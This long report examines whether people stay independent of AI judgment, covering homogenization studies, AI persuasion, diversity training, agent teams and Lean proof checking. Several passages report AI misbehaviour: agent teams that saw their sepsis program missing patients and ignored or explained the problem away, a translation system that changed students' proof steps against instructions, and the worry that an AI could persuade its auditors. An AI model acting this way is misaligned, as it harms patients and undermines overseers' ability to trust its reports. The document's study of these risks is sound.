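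The proof is weaker evidence about variety. A mathematical search has to succeed only once, so a system could produce thousands of similar failures and still find a proof. The result does not show how many different approaches the AI could have taken, or whether other copies would have taken the same one. Variety still matters, however. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) points out that repeated attempts at a proof help only if they follow different lines of reasoning. *PRISM* (2026) adds that when a model keeps returning to the same few answers, rarer and better ones become harder to find.

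Many other decisions cannot be checked this way. A city choosing a long-term housing plan cannot test a thousand proposals and keep the one that works. If every copy of an AI system proposes a version of the same plan, the city may never learn that a better one was available.

### What a population of copies could produce

Most of these studies gave a model the same short request many times, and the model wrote each answer without seeing the others. Agents that work together can avoid repeating each other, so their ideas may be more varied than the studies suggest.

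The metaphors about time suggest that models can produce many ideas that they rarely give first. Schaeffer and colleagues counted 144 different comparisons among the 2,150 answers from the original models. One model had answered with long lists of options, and without its 50 answers the total fell to 78.

Other prompts had more limited effects. Asking the 15 newer models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most language models would say, cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) also found that prompts could make individual ideas more novel, yet models from different developers still proposed similar solutions, mostly involving digital technology. Developers can also train models to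 give more varied answers.

The low variety of single answers therefore does not prove that a population of copies has a narrow range of ideas. To find out what people would add, researchers would have to let the copies list as many ideas as they could, then count the good human ideas still missing. The peer-review study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues comes closest to this. It counted the good human criticisms that three AI reviewers had missed, but it limited each AI review to five points.

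## Evidence on whether people stay independent once they use AI

People's ideas and mistakes differ from those of AI models, but most of the evidence for this comes from people who worked without AI. If people start asking the same few models for advice, they may pick up the models' mistakes and become less useful as a check.

Suppose that people and an AI estimate the same quantity. Each person's error has a variance of 1, the AI's does too, and the two are unrelated. Everyone who consults the AI gets the same answer. If each person then moves a fraction *w* of the way towards that answer, the person's expected squared error becomes

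(1 − *w*)² + *w*²

and the correlation between the person's error and the AI's rises from 0 to *w* / √((1 − *w*)² + *w*²). The last two columns of the table give the squared error of the average of 100 people, which depends on how alike their errors were before they consulted the AI.

| Weight on the AI's answer | One person's squared error | Correlation with the AI | Average of 100 people, errors unrelated at first | Average of 100 people, errors correlated at 0.3 at first |
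|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Each person becomes more accurate by listening to the AI, but someone who moves halfway towards its answer will usually err in the same direction as the AI. The AI's advice makes the crowd's average much worse if people's errors were unrelated at first, but a little advice improves the average if their errors already correlated at 0.3, because the AI has information that the crowd lacked.

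### Experiments on writing and ideas

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found a similar pattern in fiction, where AI ideas improved individual stories but made them less diverse as a group. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings (roughly, how publishable a story was) by 9.0%. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained most, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

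Access to AI ideas also made the stories more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with access to one AI idea and by 0.72 points with access to five. Each increase is about a tenth of the full range of scores among unassisted stories, so the loss of variety was modest. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, by Doshi, Hauser and their co-authors in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes the same pattern in later experiments, including caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

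Other experiments have mostly had similar results. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using AI with people working alone. A shorter version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports that work done with AI was more alike by about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity follows a bell curve, then 59% of the time a randomly chosen piece of assisted work would be more similar to its group than a randomly chosen piece of unassisted work is to its own. If AI had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

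The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives the example of improving public transport, as opposed to listing creative uses for a paperclip. Reviewing a patch or planning a city's housing is more like the transport problem, so the average across all tasks may understate the effect on such work.

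People's ideas may also stay more alike after they stop using AI. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (*When ChatGPT is gone*, 2024) gave 31 students ChatGPT for five days of creative tasks, while 30 others worked alone. The two groups' ideas were equally varied beforehand. A month later, when everyone listed uses for a sponge without help, the former ChatGPT users' ideas had an average similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.33 for the others. Their ideas were no longer rated as more creative, but some of the added similarity remained. This was one short task with about 30 people in each group, and de Rooij and Biskjaer found few other studies that tested for a lasting effect.

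Autocomplete can influence what people write even when they never ask for ideas. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and draft an email asking for leave. Some of them saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. It tended to suggest pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. The suggestions made writing more alike within each country and made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'.

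Part of this effect arose because GPT-4o wrote much of the text, supplying 53% of the characters in the assisted Indian essays and 42% in the American ones. The essays also may not reflect the writers' own preferences, since someone who accepted "sushi" to finish a paid task may still prefer biryani.

### Changes in published writing

Outside the laboratory, researchers can compare what people published before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *AI与人* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a feature in *Nature*, describes an analysis of more than 400,000 scientific articles. After the release, scientists published more articles each, and the articles became more alike in content and style. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI tools from other changes, such as many scientists taking up the same fashionable subject.

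*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) gives somewhat better evidence because it looks specifically at papers that show signs of AI assistance. Those from outside the United States became more similar to American scientific writing after ChatGPT's release, which had not been happening before. The changes were small, as the average similarity was already above 0.8.

*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) tested whether words that AI overuses became more common in news after ChatGPT's release. Juzek gave GPT-4.1-mini the first half of up to 100,000 sentences per language and compared its endings with the real ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. He then took the 20 words that the model overused most in each language and counted them in news from before and after ChatGPT. Their use rose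 in 26 languages and fell in eight, with an average increase of 15.1%. The use of comparison words, which the model used about as often as people did, fell by 4.5%.

Juzek cautions that the result is only a correlation. The mix of news sites in the data changed over time, and some of the words were already becoming slightly more common before 2022. Some of the later articles may also contain AI-written text, so the counts may partly measure AI's vocabulary rather than a change in the journalists' own.

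### Wording and judgment

Using the same AI to polish their writing can make people's wording more alike without making their judgments less independent. For example, two doctors who use it on their notes may end up with nearly identical sentences, even though one has found a tumour and the other has not.

AI editing seems to change style more than meaning. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises a study in which Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and had three older models rewrite thousands of them. Rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%, but in 87% of cases the original and rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning. *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025) warns that AI may add words unrelated to a paper's scientific content, which could mislead researchers who use word counts to track changes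 in thinking.

Wording can also hide a loss of independence. 刘 reports that more and more people deliberately avoid words that sound like AI. Someone could do that and still repeat an AI's wrong diagnosis. To test independence directly, researchers need to ask people questions with known answers and compare their errors with the AI's, both before and after they start using it.

A few studies measure more than wording. University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes an analysis of 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics scientists studied. Choosing a topic takes judgment, so this measure is closer than wording to the kind of independence a human check needs. However, the analysis covers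 all kinds of AI tools, and scientists may simply have moved to topics with enough data for those tools.

An autocomplete experiment gives more direct evidence that AI can change people's opinions. According to 刘, researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or oppose social media while it suggested text to people. The suggestions affected what people wrote, and a survey weeks later still found an effect on their views of social media and even the death penalty.

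### Persuasion

AI can also change people's minds by arguing with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. AI moved opinion about 13 points more than a non-political chat did, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters, including four world champions, and 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a charity.

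AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much information it can deliver. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached for about eight hours on how it had beaten them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the change in opinion after a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If many copies of a model argued for the same mistaken conclusion, they could therefore push many people in the same direction. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that an AI with harmful goals could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

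AI's effect on people's opinions depends on how it is used. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model shifted opinion when told to argue for a side, but had no measurable effect when it only gave information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message.

These results are more reassuring about everyday use than about reviewing, because a reviewer who asks an AI about a case usually gets a verdict with reasons and can ask follow-up questions. Still, political opinions are a poor substitute for questions with right answers.

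### Forecasters after ChatGPT

The best evidence that people can stay independent comes from skilled forecasters. Spiro compared human and AI biases and found no growing resemblance after ChatGPT's release. Spiro also studied 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release. If forecasters had begun to copy language models, the crowd's forecasts should have moved towards the models' answers.

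The crowd's forecasts moved slightly toward the models', but they would also have done so if forecasters were learning more about what was going to happen. Spiro therefore controlled for the eventual outcome. For every 10 percentage points by which the models' forecast exceeded the crowd's earlier one, the crowd's forecast then rose by only 0.23 points more than expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

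This is weak evidence of independence, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and an effect three times as large would still fit the data. The later forecasts begin in February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old. Metaculus also combines forecasts using a median, which a few people copying an AI would barely change. Its forecasters were much more accurate than the models in the study, so they had little reason to copy the models. People who know less than the AI they consult may behave differently. Spiro suggests randomly assigning forecasters to work with or without AI assistance.

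### Ways to preserve independence

One safeguard is to have people record their judgment before they see the AI's. An organisation that has only a person's final answer cannot separate that person's opinion from the AI's unless it knows how much the AI influenced them.

Everett and colleagues' trial with physicians tested this order, but it measured the quality of the answers rather than how far the physicians' errors stayed independent of the AI's. Recording an answer before consulting the AI also does not protect against influence from earlier use. If a doctor has learned a mistaken rule from a chatbot over several months, the doctor's first answer will contain the same mistake.

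Another safeguard is to keep some reviewers unassisted. Shi and colleagues came closest to testing this in a non-randomised comparison, in which unassisted people corrected 37% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors and assisted people corrected 21%.

An organisation could repeat this comparison on its own work by randomly assigning cases to assisted and unassisted reviewers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as 37% versus 21%, it would need about 120 known AI errors in each group. That means about 340 cases per group if the AI is wrong on 35% of them, but 2,400 if it is wrong on 5%, so a loss of independence becomes harder to detect as the AI improves.

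It may also be difficult to find unassisted reviewers, as Schaeffer and colleagues' discarded pilot responses suggest. If Liu and colleagues are right that the effects of using ChatGPT can last a month, taking the tool away for one afternoon may not be enough. A stricter version would keep some people away from AI for a whole type of work, but they would lose whatever speed and accuracy it would have given them.

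Researchers have also tested ways to protect people from AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that briefly teaching people about AI helped. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, limiting AI to short, slow replies cut its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, though it remained as persuasive as the coached debaters. Both measures were aimed at AI that was trying to change someone's mind. A reviewer also has to resist an AI's honest mistakes, and withholding the AI's verdict and showing only the evidence, as Jain and colleagues did in their fact-checking study, may help more with those.

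## Attempts to get independence without people

An organisation might be able to get an independent check more cheaply than by keeping some reviewers away from AI. It could use more varied AI, divide responsibility better among similar models, or use something that is neither a person nor a model, such as a proof checker, a software test or an experiment.

### Choosing a varied panel

The easiest way to vary AI judgment is to pick existing models whose errors differ. Li and colleagues tried this with their 32 AI judges. They started with a panel of the five or seven most accurate, tried every replacement of one or two members, and kept only the panels that were more accurate than the original. From those, they picked the panel whose judges differed from human opinion in the most varied ways. On four datasets, this raised the variety count by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage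 points. The judges they dropped were all among the six most accurate and the ones they added ranked 15th or lower, so the improvement came from removing strong judges that duplicated one another.

Some of the accuracy gain is probably luck. A gain of 0.1 points is one item in 1,000, and the researchers chose each panel from thousands of candidates using the same items they scored it on. Choosing panel members also cannot help with a question that every available model gets wrong. Prompting a model to reason differently takes even less work, but it rarely worked when Byun and Wilder tried it on forecasts.

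### Rewarding different answers

Developers can also train a model to give more varied answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced a method called DARLING. It changes the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that score well. For ordinary requests, it works like this:

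1. The model writes eight answers to one request.
2. A second model scores the quality of each answer.
3. A classifier, which learned from pairs of answers that people had labelled, decides for every pair whether the two mean the same thing.
4. Each answer gets a diversity score, which is the share of the other seven answers that differ from it.
5. The program multiplies quality by diversity to get the reward.
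6. It subtracts the group's average reward. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

Suppose a request for a metaphor about time produces six answers about a river, one about a thief and one that makes no sense. The quality scores in the table are invented.

| Answer | Quality | Result if only quality counts | Diversity | Quality × diversity | Result under DARLING |
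|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River (each of six) | 0.8 | +0.10 | 0.29 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Thief | 0.7 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | +0.43 |
| Nonsense | 0.1 | −0.60 | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.17 |

Ordinary training would make the river answer even more common. DARLING promotes the thief answer instead. It multiplies the two scores, so the nonsensical answer gains nothing from being unusual.

The next table gives results for two Llama models. The win rate comes from a standard test judged by GPT-4o, and the last column is the average number of answers with different meanings per request.

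| Model | Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Before this training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Llama 8B | Quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Llama 8B | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B | Before this training | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B | Quality only | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Llama 70B | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING mostly prevented the smaller model from losing variety, and it made the larger model clearly more varied than before. The comparison somewhat favours DARLING, because its classifier was trained on the same human labels that the variety benchmark uses.

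The results on competition maths matter more for a population of copies. A small Qwen model trained with DARLING solved 26.9% of problems in a single attempt, compared with 23.4% when trained for quality alone. With 128 attempts, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. Copies of the model therefore solved more problems together, though someone would still have to recognise the right attempt, and all 128 failed on 39% of the problems.

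Superficial variety is easy to produce. When the researchers rewarded unusual wording instead of different meaning, the model sometimes switched languages or added remarks about how hard the problem was. The researchers did not measure error correlation, so DARLING may vary a model's answers without removing the misconceptions behind its repeated mistakes.

### Models trained apart

A more ambitious approach would be to train models on separate data with different methods. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by training large language models on separate collections of text and measuring how often they fail on the same questions.

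Related evidence is mixed. In Bommasani and colleagues' experiments, systems that shared training data were more likely to fail the same people, so training on separate data should reduce shared failures. But Go programs that learned from separate games still shared the ring weakness, and work on Mamba suggests that changing a language model's architecture may not be enough.

Separation would also leave each model with less text to learn from, so each might make larger errors. Suppose two models' errors correlate at 0.6 when they share data and at 0.2 when they do not. By the formula for effective votes, the average of the separated pair is more accurate than that of the pair sharing data as long as each model's squared error rises by less than a third. If separation lowered the correlation only to 0.5, the limit would be under 7%.

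Developers would then be tempted to combine what the models had learned. Goel and colleagues argue that training a strong model on a weaker model's answers could improve it more than earlier estimates suggested, if the training made full use of what only the weaker model had learned. But transferring that knowledge would probably make the two models' errors more alike.

Edge's *Another Kind Of Diversity* goes much further, proposing that some AI systems be put in unfamiliar places, such as the surface of the moon or deep ocean trenches, and left to educate themselves without human contact. If they developed the same mathematical concepts as people, that would be evidence that mathematics is not merely a human invention. Agreement between judges with such separate histories would be much stronger evidence than agreement between copies. However, the essay argues for the idea without testing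 it, and an AI that had learned only about the moon might know too little about tumours or tax law to be a useful check on judgments about either.

### Giving similar models different roles

A team of agents can miss a problem that any one of them could have found. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that ran entirely on one Claude model. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, so it could not meet both targets, and the researchers measured how many cases each program caught. In the teams, a manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a coder.

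With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone is therefore a poor way to predict how a team of its copies will behave.

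Shared error cannot explain these gaps, because one copy working alone did better than nine working together. To find the cause, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and so found fewer of its failures. When they did notice that the program was missing sick patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and first studied it in bystanders who failed to help in emergencies.

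Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways of organising the teams. The table shows each one's estimated gain over an ordinary team on the sepsis task, averaged across models, and how much of that gain disappeared after they accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
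|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with the authority to change any file. This worked well on average, but results varied across models. Adding a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements made it more reliable. The document seems to have helped by making agents more cautious, since it hardly changed how often they tested the program.

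Mutual critique did not reliably help. It made little difference whether each coder had a dedicated reviewer, coders reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed everything, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system.

Responsibility explained less of the gap on the recommender task, where differences in testing, discovering and fixing consistently accounted for part of it only with Opus 4.7. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. An independent ethics lead raised the Opus 4.1 teams' score above the single agent's. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams of other companies' models may behave differently.

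An organisation can distinguish shared error from diffused responsibility by giving one copy of the model the whole task. If that copy finds the problem, the team probably needs a clear owner for safety. If it also misses the problem, a safety lead running on the same model probably will too. The Django patches are probably an example of shared error, since repeating Claude Opus 5.5's reviews never changed a verdict. Human reviewers can also assume that someone else has checked, so adding a person without a clear role might not help much.

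### What a proof checker verifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms (a few basic assumptions), and results it has already checked. The kernel was not trained on human writing, so it does not share language models' misconceptions. It rejects a wrong proof even if a thousand copies of a model all produce it.

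On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated proofs of two long-sought results, with versions in Lean. One concerns the number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices (grids of numbers). The obvious method takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true minimum to be 2 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The new proof establishes that the minimum is exactly 9/4.

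The written proof is 111 pages long, but the statement that Lean verifies is in a short file. The file defines which operations a program may use, counts each operation as one unit, requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly, and states that the exponent is 9/4. A tool called Comparator checks that a Lean proof proves exactly the given statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Someone who trusts Lean and Comparator has to understand the short file, but not the 111 pages.

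The other result concerns the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The usual method takes about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. OpenAI proved that the minimum in the standard theoretical model is about *N* times the square root of log *N*. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that a blogger rebuilt and rechecked the Lean proof within a day. The build took about four hours on a personal computer. As a test, the blogger changed the claimed exponent from 1/2 to 1/3, and the software correctly rejected it.

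A checker can have bugs too, so it helps to run several written by different programmers. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes rebuilding 592 modules of Lean code from the matrix result. Two checkers, one written in C++ and one in Rust, accepted them.

Mathematicians check such work far more slowly. In October, Harvey (2026) assessed another of OpenAI's results, a faster way to multiply large whole numbers, in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*. Harvey, an expert on the problem, judged the result plausible but had not checked most of the details, and had relied on long discussions with Claude Fable 5.1 to understand the new algorithms. Claude comes from a different developer than the model that found the result, but the case shows that human review of advanced work can come to depend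 on AI.

### Whether the statement is the intended one

Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In the matrix result, the written theorem allows programs to use division, but the Lean version does not. Maier explains that this matters little for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that one can remove divisions over infinite number systems without changing the exponent. Still, Lean did not check the written theorem's exact lower limit on the number of multiplications and divisions. In the Fourier result, it did not check a consequence for multiplying polynomials.

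Unchecked parts can contain mistakes. In October, OpenAI withdrew three unformalized manuscripts from the same collection after someone found a sign error.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how a small error in translating a theorem into Lean can change its meaning. The example is the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (roughly, one that is closed and bounded) reaches a highest value somewhere in the set. One Lean version is false because it omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point. Another reverses the order of two phrases, so it states only that for every point, some point is at least as high, not that one point is at least as high as all the others. The reversed version is trivially true because each point is as high as itself, so an AI could prove it and Lean would accept the proof.

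Translating a proof into Lean can also hide a mistake in the written argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes a user who gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true statement and asked for a Lean translation. The chatbot returned a different, correct proof, which passed Lean's check but did not confirm the user's argument.

This happens more often when a step is incorrect, which is when a check is most needed. *LeanSide* (2026) reports on a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). A common cause was that Lean could not process a student's small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, so the system kept revising the step until Lean could process it. The system did this despite instructions to preserve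 the student's meaning even when the student was wrong.

Software can catch some formal statements that don't match the original question. If a question has only one answer but Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal version must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used this method to flag 1.8% of the problems GPT-5.6 Sol translated and 5.4% of the statements from open-weight models. The true rates may be higher, because the method misses any wrong statement that still permits only one answer.

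Other projects ask AI to compare the two versions. For each of the 200 formal statements in *OpenFrontiers* (2026), one AI reviewer compared the statement with its source clause by clause, while another looked for loopholes that would make it easy to prove or refute. They asked for repairs to 22 statements and found no serious problems afterwards. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but it still relies on AI judgment, and both reviewers could misread a phrase in the same way. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the ten results also wrote the Lean versions, so one misunderstanding could affect both. A mathematician would provide a useful check here by reading the short formal statement, which takes a small fraction of the effort of reading the proof.

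### Tests and experiments

A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected one. The computer running the test has none of a model's misconceptions, but whoever chose the inputs might share them. Suppose an AI writes a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The function will pass tests for 2023 and 2024. A test for 1900, which was not a leap year, would expose the mistake, but an AI that overlooked the exception for century years is unlikely to write that test. Many of the Django patches also passed the usual tests but failed stricter ones.

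Random inputs avoid this dependence on the AI's choices, if someone knows the right outputs. If a program passes 1,000 random tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 0.3% of inputs of that kind. That may be good enough for everyday use, but not against an opponent who searches for the rare failures. KataGo could have played thousands of ordinary games without encountering the ring attack.

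Experimental results depend on the physical world, so they can contradict what every model and every person believes. But an experiment tests only what it was designed to test. For example, a compound that kills bacteria in a dish may still harm patients. If similar AI systems design an experiment and interpret its results, their shared errors can affect both the design and the interpretation.

Experiments are also slow. If AI lets scientists propose hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, testing will become the bottleneck.

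A laboratory with more hypotheses than it can test has to choose among them. If copies of one model make that choice, they may keep picking the same kinds of experiment and never test a promising idea that the model underrates. People aren't needed to settle the results, but they could help by choosing some of the experiments.

### Comparing the substitutes

The table compares these options with people. The entries are rough, since nobody has measured all of them on the same questions.

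| Check | Independence from the models' shared errors | Cost | Speed | Range of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More varied AI | Partial, because errors correlate across developers | Low for existing models, very high for new ones trained apart | Seconds to hours | Almost any |
| Different roles for similar models | None, but corrects neglected checks | Low | About as fast as the team | Almost any |
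| Proof checker | Very high, if the formal statement is right | Low to run, higher to write the formal proof | Minutes to hours | Mathematics and exactly specified programs |
| Software tests | High, if someone independent chooses them | Usually low | Seconds to hours | What a program does on the tested inputs |
| Physical experiments | High, if the design and interpretation are sound | Often high | Hours to years | Measurable facts |
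| People | Partial, and possibly falling as they use AI | High | Minutes to weeks | Almost any they know enough about |

The most independent checker is not always the most useful, because accuracy matters too. In the earlier example, an AI is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions, and a proof checker or a test can settle every disagreement. The next table compares the person in that example with two AIs that could raise objections instead.

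| Second checker | Its error rate | Error correlation with the AI | Share of the AI's errors it catches | Mistaken objections per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy | 5% | 0.9 | 10% | 0.5 |
| A model of another lineage | 5% | 0.6 | 38% | 1.9 |
| A person | 20% | 0.3 | 28% | 16.4 |

In this example, the second model catches more errors than the person and raises far fewer mistaken objections, even though its errors are more like the first model's. The person catches more errors only if the correlation between the two models is above about 0.7. When people are nearly as accurate as the second model, they can be the better check, as they were on most of Shi and colleagues' datasets.

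The calculation also depends on having a way to settle disagreements. No proof, test or experiment can settle how much mercy a defendant deserves, for example. On such questions, the remaining alternative to human judgment is more varied AI systems, which are only partly independent and whose objections are as hard to verify as a person's.

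## Arguments about whether advanced AI would still want human judgment

The substitutes for human judgment that exist today are imperfect, but a much more capable AI might build better ones. Some writers argue that even a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything) would still have reason to consult people. One version of the argument runs as follows:

1. A population of AI systems with shared origins makes some errors that none of its members can detect.
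2. People make different errors.
3. Nothing cheaper than people supplies the same difference.
4. The population would therefore gain by consulting people.

One argument is that even an AI that cares nothing for people would want human judgment, because almost any goal gives it a reason to want accurate beliefs. But this also requires that people are accurate enough to help and that the AI can tell when they are right.

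*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) gives some support to the claim that similar AI systems have difficulty detecting errors they share. It explains why telling a model to criticise itself may not help. If the model's training left out a certain chemical interaction, its self-criticism will generally miss it too.

Still, similar AI systems can sometimes detect errors they share. A failed prediction can expose an error that every copy makes, and the program that found KataGo's weakness used the same kind of network as KataGo.

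Human errors seem to differ from each other as well as from AI's. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) compared the predictions of human researchers and AI models. The human predictions were more varied and gained more from being combined, even when the two crowds were the same size. This may be because the models have absorbed much of the same knowledge, so an extra model adds less than an extra scientist. But a larger gain does not necessarily make the human crowd more accurate, because a crowd that starts out worse has more room to improve.

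Most of the dispute is about whether anything cheaper could supply the same difference.

### Labour, records and backup

Older versions of the argument gave other reasons for AI to need people. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would need people to help them reproduce. In 2012, researchers surveying proposals for managing AI risk asked in an online discussion for more examples of the claim that AI would preserve people because it needed something from them. They had found only two written sources, one of them Butler.

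One participant proposed that a superintelligence would study its own origins, including humanity, to work out what kinds of aliens it might meet. Others replied that a single human generation might supply enough data, that the AI could run simulations instead, and that other AIs could be more varied than people and so better to study. Someone also pointed out that being studied would not guarantee anyone a good life.

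Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who expected AI to surpass people suddenly, offered a different reason in his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007). According to the host's summary, he thought AIs would be wise enough to keep people as a backup, because human minds can work without massive connectivity. Vinge answered "about four hours" when the host asked how long AIs would be smart enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them.

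Vinge's idea gives an AI a reason to keep people alive as a backup, but no reason to ask their opinion while the computers are running. If a solar storm disabled every computer network, people could survive and rebuild even if they agreed with the AI on every question. The idea also works only if people can feed themselves without AI. And an AI might prefer to store disconnected computers deep underground, since they would be more predictable than people.

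Vinge's notes for the talk contain an idea closer to independent judgment, though he applied it to humanity. People have only one history to learn from, so they cannot know how dangerous nuclear deterrence is. He imagined up to thousands of separate settlements in space comparing their experiences, much as medical researchers learn about diet by following many patients. AI systems descended from one model are in a similar position, and they could compare their own history with humanity's. But the comparison is poor if most of what they know came from human history.

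### Unpredictable does not mean informative

Some later writers argue that an AI would need people because it could not predict them. *AI Needs Us?* starts from the fact that some data cannot be compressed, so no program much shorter than the data can reproduce it. There are also processes whose outcome an observer can learn only by letting them run. If human society is like this, an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would have to keep people around and watch them.

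Commenters objected that this argument would give the same AI an equally good reason to turn people into computers, because the only way to learn more digits of π is to keep computing them. Another commenter argued that an AI could create things far more interesting than anything that already exists.

There is a further problem if the AI wants people's judgment rather than their company. Let *T* be the truth, *Y* a person's answer and *K* everything the AI already knows. In information theory,

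information that *Y* adds about *T*, given *K* ≤ uncertainty about *Y*, given *K*

If an AI can predict a person's answer perfectly, asking gives it no new information. But an answer the AI can't predict isn't necessarily informative. A fair coin flip is as unpredictable as a yes-or-no answer can be, yet it gives no information about whether a tumour is malignant. A doctor's surprising answer is useful if it comes from something the doctor felt during an examination, but not if it comes from a random fluctuation in the brain.

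The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, speculates that human choices may depend on unknown quantum states in the brain. If so, no machine could predict a person far into the future without measurements that changed the person, because physics forbids perfect copies of such states. This would make people unique but not better advisers, since the states would carry no information about tumours, for example. Aaronson also says that human specialness is no defence against an AI that does not care about it.

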